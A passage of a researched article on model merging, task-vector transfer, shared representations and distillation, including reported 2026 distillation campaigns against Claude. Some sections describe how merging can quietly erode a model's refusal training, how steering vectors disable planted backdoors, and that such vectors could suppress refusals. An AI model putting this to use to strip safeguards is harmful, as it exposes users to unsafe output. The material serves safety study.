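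For TIES-Merging, the settings explain much of this. Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of each variant's changes and used a scaling factor of 0.1. According to their formula, a merge of twelve variants also divides the sum by 12, so each remaining change has 1/120 of its original strength, and the merged model can hardly move away from the base. The researchers chose these settings in a separate search, so larger values may have done worse, but the result doesn't show that removing sign conflicts is useless in general.

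The study also sets a demanding standard, because its benchmarks test whether merging makes a model better all round. A merged model could fall short of that and still keep much of its specialists' skill. Hitit and colleagues cite earlier work in which merged models retained much of each specialist's performance in its own field but didn't surpass it.

### How long and how the variants trained

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights as specialists in mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual tasks and safety, using 10,000 examples for each. They found the point at which each specialist's loss on unseen examples was lowest, which is where developers normally stop training. They saved versions from a quarter of that training time to five times as much, and merged the five specialists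 at each stage.

Plain averaging worked best when the specialists had trained for a quarter to three quarters of the usual time. By five times the usual time, the merged model's accuracy had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points on average, and by up to 45 points on individual subjects such as mathematics. TIES-Merging worked best with specialists trained for 1.5 to 5 times the usual time, depending on model size, and then scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than with specialists trained for the usual time.

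The loss barrier between specialists grew with training but stayed below 0.35 even at the longest duration. (Kozodoi and colleagues measure the barrier against the average of the two models' losses, and Choi and Kim measure it against the straight line between those losses, so the figures aren't directly comparable.) They conclude that the specialists were still in their shared basin and that the damage came from noise and conflicting changes within it. A low barrier therefore doesn't guarantee that skills will survive merging, because it describes the loss between two models, and a merge of five can still do much worse on a particular task.

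The safety specialist is a good case of one skill competing with four others. It had learned to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers counted how often each merged model refused requests from a standard set:

| Refusals (%) | 2B, usual length | 2B, 3 times | 2B, 5 times | 4B, usual length | 4B, 3 times | 4B, 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 12.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
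| Task arithmetic | 30.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 42.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| TIES | 36.0 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| DARE with TIES | 37.5 | 40.5 | 45.5 | 53.5 | 60.0 | 61.5 |

Plain averaging always did worst here. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend training specialists for two to five times the usual length before merging with TIES or DARE, because they say both methods then retain more refusals. The 4B results fit this advice, but the 2B model merged with TIES refused less than half as often at three times the usual length. A developer who looked only at average accuracy when merging that model could remove much of its safety training without noticing. The same can happen with a variant of model soups that adds specialists one at a time, because it keeps a specialist only if accuracy improves and can leave out the safety specialist.

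Other evidence on long training is mixed. Kozodoi and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which overtrained specialists made merging worse in vision models and an older kind of language model, even with TIES and DARE. They suggest that their results differ from that study's because of how many weights were trained. Kozodoi and colleagues trained only small adapters on top of the base model, which may also have kept the specialists in the same basin. Their advice may therefore not apply to fine-tuning all the weights.

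*A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why there should be a best length of training between averages. Theories of repeated averaging usually predict that longer training between averages brings the merged model closer to the best fit on the training data. Li and colleagues divide the merged model's error into its distance from that best fit and how much worse it does on new data than on the training data. Longer training reduces the first part but increases the second, so performance should rise and then fall. Their experiments, on 20 image-classification tasks and thousands of fine-tuned models, followed this pattern. In their analysis, TIES and DARE help because they remove some of the changes made by fine-tuning, which reduces the disagreement between tasks.

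The settings of the optimiser matter as well, even when they make no visible difference to the separate models. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, combined the main settings into one measure of how noisy training is:

$$\tilde S=\frac{\eta}{B(1-\mu)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the number of examples in a batch and $\mu$ is the momentum. For networks that classify CIFAR-100 images, the researchers compared learning rates of 0.2 and 0.01, a twentyfold difference in noise. The separate models reached about 75% accuracy in both cases. Averaging two of them added a median of 1.2 percentage points at the higher rate and 0.2 at the lower. Smaller batches and more momentum had effects similar to those of a higher learning rate. With too much noise, the benefit disappeared.

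*Weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, also affects how much averaging helps. In networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant doesn't change the output, but larger weights make the gradients smaller. Weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the effective step size large. On TinyImageNet, another image dataset, the best weight decay setting gave a median gain of 1.2 points from averaging, compared with 0.5 for the other settings. Too much weight decay made both the separate models and the average fail.

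Zhang and colleagues worked mostly with small vision networks and a two-layer language model, so the size of these effects in large language models is uncertain. They also found that image models fine-tuned with moderately high noise merged best with each other but poorly with models trained at a different noise level. So two variants of one base model can be hard to combine because their developers chose different learning rates, which developers often don't report when they publish a model.

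### Bits exchanged and skills retained

Hinton's explanation of why chatbots know so much holds for training on many machines. Copies that average their weights at every step learn exactly what one learner with all the data would. But the number of bits exchanged doesn't explain why averaging works, because most of those bits are evidently redundant or even harmful. DiLoCo sends hundreds of times less data than synchronised training and produces a similar model. In the experiments of Kozodoi and colleagues, DARE discards a random half of each specialist model's weight changes, yet the merged models keep more refusals than under plain averaging, which uses every change.

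The size of the message is also a poor measure of how much each copy can receive. If a thousand copies, each with a trillion weights, average their changes, a thousand trillion numbers are reduced to a trillion. The result has no more room for facts than any one copy had. If only one copy has read about an obscure disease, a single average reduces the changes it made to a thousandth of their strength. Adding the changes instead of averaging them would keep that copy's changes at full strength, but it would do the same for the changes of the other 999.

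One example among a thousand has just as little influence on a synchronised step, but training then continues from the shared weights. If the model still gets the disease wrong, the next pass through the data produces another gradient that pushes in the same direction and accounts for how the other examples have changed the weights. A single merge at the end allows no such correction. Copies could therefore pool a great deal of knowledge if they synchronised repeatedly and kept access to their data, whereas averaging specialists that have finished training and no longer synchronise is likely to pool much less.

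Conversations with users do not change a chatbot's weights, so the copies serving those users have no weight changes to average until a developer trains on the conversations.

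## Networks trained from different starting points

Averaging works for variants of one base model because they inherit its internal arrangement. Networks that start from different random weights can learn exactly the same thing and still store it in arrangements that don't match, even with only two neurons.

### One function in many arrangements

A *ReLU* neuron outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that network A has two such neurons and computes

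$$\text{relu}(x)-\text{relu}(-x)$$

If $x$ is 3, this gives $3-0=3$, and if $x$ is −3, it gives $0-3=-3$. The network therefore always outputs $x$. Network B is the same network with its two hidden neurons swapped. The swap makes no difference to the sum, but it makes a great deal of difference to anyone who averages the weights position by position:

| | Neuron 1, input weight | Neuron 1, output weight | Neuron 2, input weight | Neuron 2, output weight | Output |
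|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | $x$ |
| Network B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | $x$ |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks give the correct output, $x$, for every input, but averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs 0. Moving the weights a fraction $t$ of the way from A to B gives a network that outputs $(1-2t)^2x$, which is only a quarter of the right answer at $t=\tfrac14$. So there is a loss barrier between two networks that compute the same function. Averaging their outputs would give $x$, but that requires keeping and running both networks.

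A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ possible orders, and Song and Zheng note that a network with $L$ such layers has $(n!)^L$ equivalent settings of its weights. Ten neurons already have 3,628,800 orders. For ResNet50, a common image classifier, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about $10^{55{,}109}$ arrangements in *Git Re-Basin*. By comparison, an upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is $10^{82}$. Each training run ends up near one arrangement by chance, so two independent runs will practically never end up near the same one.

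### Matching neurons before averaging

If two independently trained networks, A and B, differed only in the order of their neurons, merging them would take one extra step, putting B's neurons in A's order. In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that order is nearly the only difference between networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, and that most of them would lie in a single basin after a suitable reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture with three methods for finding the right order.

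*Activation matching* pairs neurons that respond alike. An experimenter gives both networks the same inputs and records how strongly each hidden neuron responds. Each pair of neurons, one from A and one from B, gets a score, found by multiplying their responses to each input and adding the results. In the two-neuron example, with inputs of 2 and −1, A's first neuron and B's second neuron both respond with 2 and 0, so they score $2\times2+0\times0=4$. A's first neuron and B's first neuron never respond to the same input, so they score 0. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which here swaps B's neurons back. The experimenter reorders B's weights to match the pairing, layer by layer, which doesn't change the function B computes.

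*Weight matching* needs no data. It pairs neurons that have similar incoming and outgoing weights, but reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the layers can't be matched independently. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best overall pairing is computationally intractable in general. Their approximation holds every layer but one fixed, finds the best order for that layer, then moves on to another and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes. Their third method searches for the order by gradient descent on the loss of the averaged network. It gives slightly better results but takes much more computation.

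On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. They also merged two ResNets trained on the small images of CIFAR-10 with no barrier, which nobody had done before. But this worked only for very wide networks. *BUMP* (2026) reports that they had to be 16 to 32 times the baseline width and use a particular kind of normalisation. Later work extended the result to other kinds. At normal width a barrier remained, and on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of images, matching removed only 67% of it. Ainsworth and colleagues also failed to connect networks early in their training, and they constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect. The single basin, where it exists, is therefore a result of ordinary training and isn't guaranteed by the architecture alone.

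Extra width may help networks merge by keeping their computations separate, which would make the result a less interesting case of knowledge sharing. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) discusses research reporting that very wide networks often connect without any matching, because each network's layers barely respond to the other's computation. The merged network then behaves increasingly like an ensemble, or two models running side by side. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) similarly analyses merged networks in which the two computations proceed almost independently.

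Ainsworth and colleagues tested whether merging could pool different experience. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, so that one network trained on 20% of the images from the first 50 classes and 80% of the images from the rest, and the other trained on the opposite mixture. The merged network had a lower loss on the combined data than either original network, but not a higher accuracy. It did worse than a network trained on all the images, and worse than an ensemble of the two originals. This experiment is fairly close to a test that a commenter proposed in 2023, where one model learns only fact X and another only fact Y. But both networks had seen every class, so the experiment doesn't show whether the merged network could recognize a class that only one of them had learned.

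Merging more than two networks is harder. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed reordering the neurons of each network in turn to match the average of the other networks. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a useless network, because the networks being averaged are not yet aligned, and recommends merging networks in pairs and then merging the results.

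### Transformers have more freedom than a choice of order

In a transformer, neurons and attention heads can change places, but there are also continuous changes that leave the output alone. For two tokens with hidden states $x$ and $y$, an attention head multiplies the query $xW_Q$ with the key $yW_K$. Multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of $M$, and the change cancels:

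$$(xW_QM)(yW_KM^{-\top})^{\top}=xW_QMM^{-1}W_K^{\top}y^{\top}=xW_QW_K^{\top}y^{\top}$$

Two models can therefore pay attention to exactly the same tokens while storing different keys. (The way many models encode the position of a token restricts the choice of $M$.)

Two models' hidden states can also differ by a rotation. Each layer normalises the hidden state before using it, and the common form of normalisation depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation doesn't change. If every matrix that writes to the hidden state applies the same rotation, and every matrix that reads from it undoes that rotation, the model's output stays the same. So information that one model stores at position 700 of its hidden state may be spread over all 1,536 positions in another, and reordering the positions won't recover it.

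*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) included these rotations in the search. The researchers began with weight matching, then used gradient descent to adjust the transformation so that networks interpolated between the two models had a low loss. Two small image transformers then merged with no barrier, and two small GPT-2-style language models merged with a barrier of 0.41, down from 4.35. When the researchers allowed only permutations of the hidden state, the barrier between the language models was 1.58.

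A year later, Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tried the approach on much larger models that others had trained and published. They also learn the changes inside each attention head and transform both models, whereas Theus and colleagues move one model towards the other. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models makes no new alignments possible, so its advantage must be that gradient descent finds a good alignment more easily.

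| Pair of models | Barrier without alignment | After weight matching | After learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers, CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| ViT-L image transformers, ImageNet (Li and Shen) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language models, 160 million weights (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
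| Pythia language models, 1 billion weights (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

A language model's perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. A rise of 4.60 in the loss multiplies perplexity by about 100, while a rise of 0.23 multiplies it by about 1.26. Weight matching barely helped the larger models, so nearly all of their improvement came from training the alignment on data.

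The barrier also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights. It was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, another open language model. Li and Shen suggest that the data, the starting weights or the course of training may be responsible. Their method needs models with compatible architectures, dimensions and tokenisers, which still excludes most pairs of language models from different developers.

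These results answer one of the objections from the 2023 thread, that averaging is impossible unless the models share their starting weights, but they don't show that averaging passes on anything useful. Even the merged Pythia models were slightly worse at the highest point of the barrier than the originals were on average, and the test used general text from Wikipedia, which each original could already predict. Nobody checked whether knowledge found in only one of the originals carried over to the merged model. Li and Shen warn that if the methods become able to combine abilities, they could make it easier to assemble a harmful set of them and harder to establish which models a merged model came from.

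### Moving a task vector to another base model

Instead of merging two whole models, developers often just want to carry their fine-tuning over from an old base model to a new one without repeating it. But their task vector describes changes to the old model's weights, and adding it to the new model's weights is unlikely to have the same effect.

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, translate the directions first. Their method, THESEUS, works on one layer at a time:

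1. Run both base models on the same inputs and record what enters and leaves the layer.
2. Find the rotation $R_{\text{in}}$ that best turns the old model's incoming activations into the new model's, and the rotation $R_{\text{out}}$ that does the same for outgoing ones. This is the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, which has an exact solution.
3. Convert the old task vector $\tau_A$ for that layer into one for the new model:

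$$\tau_B=R_{\text{out}}\,\tau_A\,R_{\text{in}}^{\top}$$

From right to left, $R_{\text{in}}^{\top}$ converts the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates, $\tau_A$ computes the change that fine-tuning would have made there, and $R_{\text{out}}$ converts that change back to the new model's coordinates. If the new model is wider, the old model's space becomes a subspace of the new model's space.

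The researchers tested this on two CLIP models, which match images with text. The models had the same architecture but learned from different collections of images. The table gives the new model's average accuracy on eight classification tasks. TransFusion, from *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), reorders neurons and heads and needs no data. GradFix, from *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025), uses the signs of the new model's gradients to filter the task vector.

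| What the new model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.31 |
| The old task vector, unchanged | 60.60 |
| TransFusion | 61.46 |
| GradFix, with 20 examples per class | 73.68 |
| THESEUS, with 20 examples per class | 75.47 |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.32 |

On average, THESEUS recovered a little under half of the gain from fine-tuning, but results varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 57% to 95%, close to the 99.6% that fine-tuning reached. On satellite images it rose only from 49% to 68%, while fine-tuning reached 99%. The researchers used labelled examples to choose the strength of the update, so the method involved some supervision, although it still scored 71% when they left the strength at 1.

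Moving the task vector to a wider model recovered about a third of the gain from fine-tuning, as did moving it to a model that was both wider and deeper. In the first test, random updates converted with the same rotations gained less than half a point, so the improvement came from the content of the task vector. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025), which also uses rotations, found that task vectors transferred less well when fine-tuning had changed all the weights than when it had changed only selected parts. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) aligns gradients as well as activations and reports better results than earlier methods.

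There is less evidence for language models. Rinaldi and colleagues moved task vectors from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large for five tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, then trained a simple classifier on top of the smaller model. With 20 batches of training examples, the transported vector raised average accuracy from 58% to 80%. With 100 batches, it raised accuracy only from 82% to 86%, because the classifier could already learn most of the task from the examples. A transported vector seems most useful as a head start. In the image experiments, a model that received one got as far in 50 steps of fine-tuning as a model without one did in 150.

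*Transport and Merge* (2026) goes further by fusing the weights of language models with different architectures. It uses a small set of texts to work out which parts of the models correspond. It reports consistent improvements in low-resource languages and specialist fields, but warns that the receiving model can take over biases, factual errors and unsafe behaviour from the source model.

### Do separate models converge on similar representations?

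Rotations could transfer a skill between two models only if the models represented their inputs in similar ways. Researchers had been using other methods to test for this similarity for some years.

In *stitching*, an experimenter takes the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, freezes both, and trains a simple connecting layer between them. If the combination works almost as well as the originals, the first network's lower layers produce information that the second's upper layers can use after a simple conversion. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that image networks with different random starting weights or different training objectives could be stitched with little loss of accuracy. They also improved weak networks by giving them the lower layers of networks that had trained for longer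 or on more data. This transfers learned ability, but it requires transplanting part of the better-trained network.

*Relative representations*, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, do without the connecting layer. Each model describes an input by its similarity to a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors. If one model's space is a rotated version of the other's, the rotation $R$ drops out of every comparison between an anchor $a$ and an input $x$:

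$$(Ra)\cdot(Rx)=a^{\top}R^{\top}R\,x=a\cdot x$$

A classifier trained on one model's relative representations can work on another's without further training. Both models must process the same anchors, much as Yudkowsky's two AIs would have had to look at the same apple.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that models become more alike as they improve, because they are all modelling the same world and because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Their measure takes an input, finds its nearest neighbours according to each model, and counts how many neighbours the models have in common. Among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with each other. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with image models when the language models were given captions and the image models were given the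 matching pictures. The highest score between language and vision was only about 0.16 out of 1, or about one shared neighbour in six, which is far above chance but also far below the score for identical representations. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

The strongest evidence for a common structure comes from *text embeddings*, vectors that represent whole passages and that search systems use to find passages with similar meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a translator between the embeddings of different models using two unrelated collections of vectors, with no text embedded by both models. The training rewarded translations that a second network couldn't distinguish from real vectors of the target model, that returned to the original when translated back, and that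 kept similar passages similar. For the best pairs of models, translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the target model's own vectors for the same text, and the translator matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without an error.

Embeddings of private documents therefore need the same protection as the documents themselves. Companies store these embeddings in databases, and someone who steals them may not have the model that produced them. But Jha and colleagues translated such embeddings into the space of a model they did have, and recovered some information about the content of up to 80% of a set of company emails.

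### Steering directions

A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's hidden states that changes the model's behaviour when added to those states as it runs. Researchers often find one by taking the average hidden state for texts that show a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtracting the average for texts that don't. If two models have similar representations, a steering vector from one should work in the other after being translated into the other's hidden states.

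*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors can be transferred between models of different sizes. The study converted vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights and used them to steer the 8-billion-weight model. It also transferred vectors that reduce toxic text between GPT-2 models of different sizes. The transfers worked when the vectors the models use to score output tokens had similar geometry. The Llama result is limited evidence about independently trained models, because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning an 8B model and training them partly on the outputs of larger ones. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learns a linear map from a small model's hidden states to those of a larger model in the same family. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) worked with models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma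 families. They transferred vectors that made models refuse harmful prompts and vectors that disabled a planted backdoor, so a safety team could develop such a fix on a small model and apply it to a large one. The same technique could presumably transfer a vector that suppresses refusals.

Directions can also serve as *probes*, which detect a concept in a hidden state instead of adding it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that probes and steering vectors need different translations. Suppose that the hidden states of models A and B are related by

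$$h_B\approx Mh_A+b,\qquad h_A\approx Nh_B+c$$

Adding a steering vector $\delta$ to A's state corresponds to adding $M\delta$ to B's, since the constant $b$ cancels. A probe with weights $w$ computes the score $w\cdot h_A$, which is approximately $(N^{\top}w)\cdot h_B$ plus a constant, so its weights for B are $N^{\top}w$. If B represents the first of two features at twice A's scale and the second at the same scale, the direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) for steering and (½, 1) for probing. The steering and probing conversions agree for every direction only if the map is a rotation, apart from an overall scale.

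*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests whether a rotation is enough to translate directions from one model to another. It fits the rotation to both models' directions for a set of words, then uses it to translate the first model's directions for words with different stems and steers the second model with the results. It compares these with the second model's own directions, random directions, and directions translated by a rotation fitted to mismatched words. The receiving models include image models, and the study concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

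### Similar representations are not always interchangeable

Successful conversion is weaker evidence of shared content than it seems. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu stitched networks trained for entirely different tasks into image classifiers, and the combinations worked, as did stitching in clusters of random noise. A trained connecting layer only needs inputs that fall into separable groups, because it can match those groups to the classes that the upper layers recognise. Tests that fit the map on some concepts and try it on others, or that fit it without labels, are harder to pass this way.

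High similarity doesn't ensure that a receiver can use a representation either. Deng and colleagues replaced the keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B's cache with the most similar keys that the same model had produced for other texts. The replacements had a cosine similarity of 0.826 with the true keys, but the model then answered none of 200 questions correctly, which is worse than it had done when the passage lacked the answer. Attention depends on how strongly each key matches the query relative to the other keys, so a small change in the keys can shift attention to a different token. The precision a transfer needs depends on how the receiving model uses the result. A steering vector needs less because the model adds it to its hidden state, so it only has to point in roughly the right direction.

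Transfer also depends on the kind of knowledge. The steering vectors that transferred carried tendencies the receiving models could already display, such as refusing or avoiding toxic language. The task vectors carried part of a skill, mostly image classification, to models that already had some of that skill. Translated embeddings come closest to carrying new information, because the vector for an email describes something the receiving model has never read. But the translated vector can capture only the email's topics, names and other properties that both models already represent.

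None of these experiments transferred a fact that one model had learned into the weights of a separately trained model that had not learned it. A fitted map may be able to do this if the fact connects only concepts that both models have. Transferring a concept that the receiver lacks is harder, because the receiver has no direction corresponding to that concept.

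## Training one model on the outputs of a different one

Distillation works even when the student and the teacher have different training histories. The student learns from the teacher's words, which mean the same to both models, so the two networks don't need to arrange what they have learned in the same way. Averaging the two-neuron networks A and B destroyed what they had learned, but a third network could learn to output $x$ by training on the outputs of either one. It would store the result in whatever arrangement its own training produced.

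### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A student can train either on the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the tokens in its vocabulary or only on the tokens that the teacher picks. Suppose that the teacher answers a prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Let $p$ stand for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v}p(v\mid x,y_{<i})\log q(v\mid x,y_{<i})$$

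where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, use the first loss for fine-tuning on any text, since it makes no difference to the formula who wrote the answer. The second becomes the first if we replace the teacher's probabilities with 1 for the token it picked and 0 for all the others.

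To see what that replacement loses, take a vocabulary of three words and the prompt "The capital of Australia is". Each training step pushes the student's score for a word up or down by an amount proportional to the target probability minus the student's own:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Student's probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
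| Push from the full probabilities | +0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Push if the teacher writes "Canberra" | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Push if the teacher writes "Sydney" | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| Push if the teacher writes "Paris" | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.80 |

The full probabilities give the student the right push at once. The student also learns from them that Sydney is a much better guess than Paris, which it can't learn from a single "Canberra". The three pushes from text average out to the right one when weighted by the teacher's probabilities, but the student needs many samples to approximate that average. Even after 20 samples, there is a 36% chance that "Paris" has never come up, and most prompts in real training text occur only once.

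A model computes the list of probabilities from one hidden state, so a list from Qwen2.5-1.5B can convey at most 24,576 bits, compared with 17.2 for a written token.

Developers can help the student learn more from the small probabilities by raising the *temperature* $\tau$. The model divides all its scores by $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities. At $\tau=2$, the teacher's probabilities in the example become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual form of this loss, which applies the same temperature to the student, multiplies the result by $\tau^2$ and can add a second term for the correct answers.

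Training on probabilities, unlike training on text, requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a vocabulary that corresponds between the two models. Otherwise, token 500 might be "dog" for the teacher and a comma for the student. A company that can only chat with a rival's model will usually have to train on text.

### How closely a student matches its teacher

Both losses are computed only on the chosen prompts. If none of them is about Australia, the student can improve on that subject only by generalising from the others. The developer also has to pay for the teacher's answers and a training run, and the student may still not closely resemble the teacher.

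Stanton and colleagues measured how often a student and its teacher gave the same top answer to new images. A small network trained on handwritten digits agreed with a teacher of the same design more than 99% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a larger network agreed with a teacher of the same design less than 80% of the time, even with extra synthetic images to learn from. The highest agreement on CIFAR-100, 86%, came from a student trained on the averaged predictions of five networks. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much, so much of this agreement existed only because both models were often right.

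The gap came mostly from difficulty in training, not from a lack of capacity, since a student with the teacher's architecture could have matched the teacher perfectly. After 300 passes through its training images, one student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of them, and after 5,000 passes, on 83%. Students that copied their teachers poorly could still classify images well, and some were more accurate than their teachers, which would be impossible for an exact copy.

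This study also tested whether a shared training history helps. Students that began from the teacher's own random starting weights agreed with it on 77.1% of new images, compared with 77.2% for students that began from different random weights. Agreement on the training images rose to nearly 100% only when the student's starting weights included enough of the teacher's *final* weights (37.5% in this test) for training to end in the teacher's basin. Those final weights had already given the student much of the teacher's knowledge.

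In the later *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students never fully agreed with their teachers either, but on small datasets those that agreed more also gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested language models on mathematical reasoning and on following instructions. In these models, however, the similarity between students' and teachers' answers had no statistically significant correlation with how well the students performed, even though distillation increased that similarity more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

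A student can also differ from its teacher in how it does a job. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined SWE-agent-LM-32B, which was trained to fix software on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The student used every type of action that its teacher used, but with less variety. Even in its successful attempts, it shared only about a fifth (0.204) of the teacher's "tool signatures", a measure of how each model used its tools. The figure for failed attempts was almost the same (0.193), so closer imitation can't have contributed much to success.

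Two models can have similar scores and still work differently inside. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) found that GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2 completed number sequences in very similar ways, although the student performed noticeably worse. BERT and DistilBERT were closer in performance but less alike in their internal workings. A developer who wants to know whether a student has kept a property of its teacher therefore has to test for that property.

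### The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but many forbid others to train competing models on their outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale with its Claude models. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools, and reasoning through tasks with many steps. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

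OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that month in a memo to a US House committee, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, CNN, 2026). Google also reported such campaigns in February, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, names seven laboratories and gives counts for five:

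| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, help with training its models |
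| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Conversation and coding |

The counts cover periods too different to compare directly. DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's about 250,000. The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added together. Anthropic gives no totals for the other two laboratories. It alleges that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax collected them through a shell company that resells access to American models.

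"Reasoning" here means the working that Claude writes out before its final answer. It gives a student model that learns from text much more to learn from than the answer alone, because the student also trains on the tokens in each intermediate step. According to Anthropic, some laboratories also used Claude as a grader. A grade contains far less information than a written answer, but it applies to something the student itself wrote.

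Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. If this is true, it was a serious breach of privacy. It would also have given the laboratories prompts that covered what real users ask for, which is hard to invent.

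NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond outside business hours. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June, and quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The Chinese government replied more fully after several US agencies issued an advisory about distillation. On 9 September, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). On 30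 September, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled its models on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

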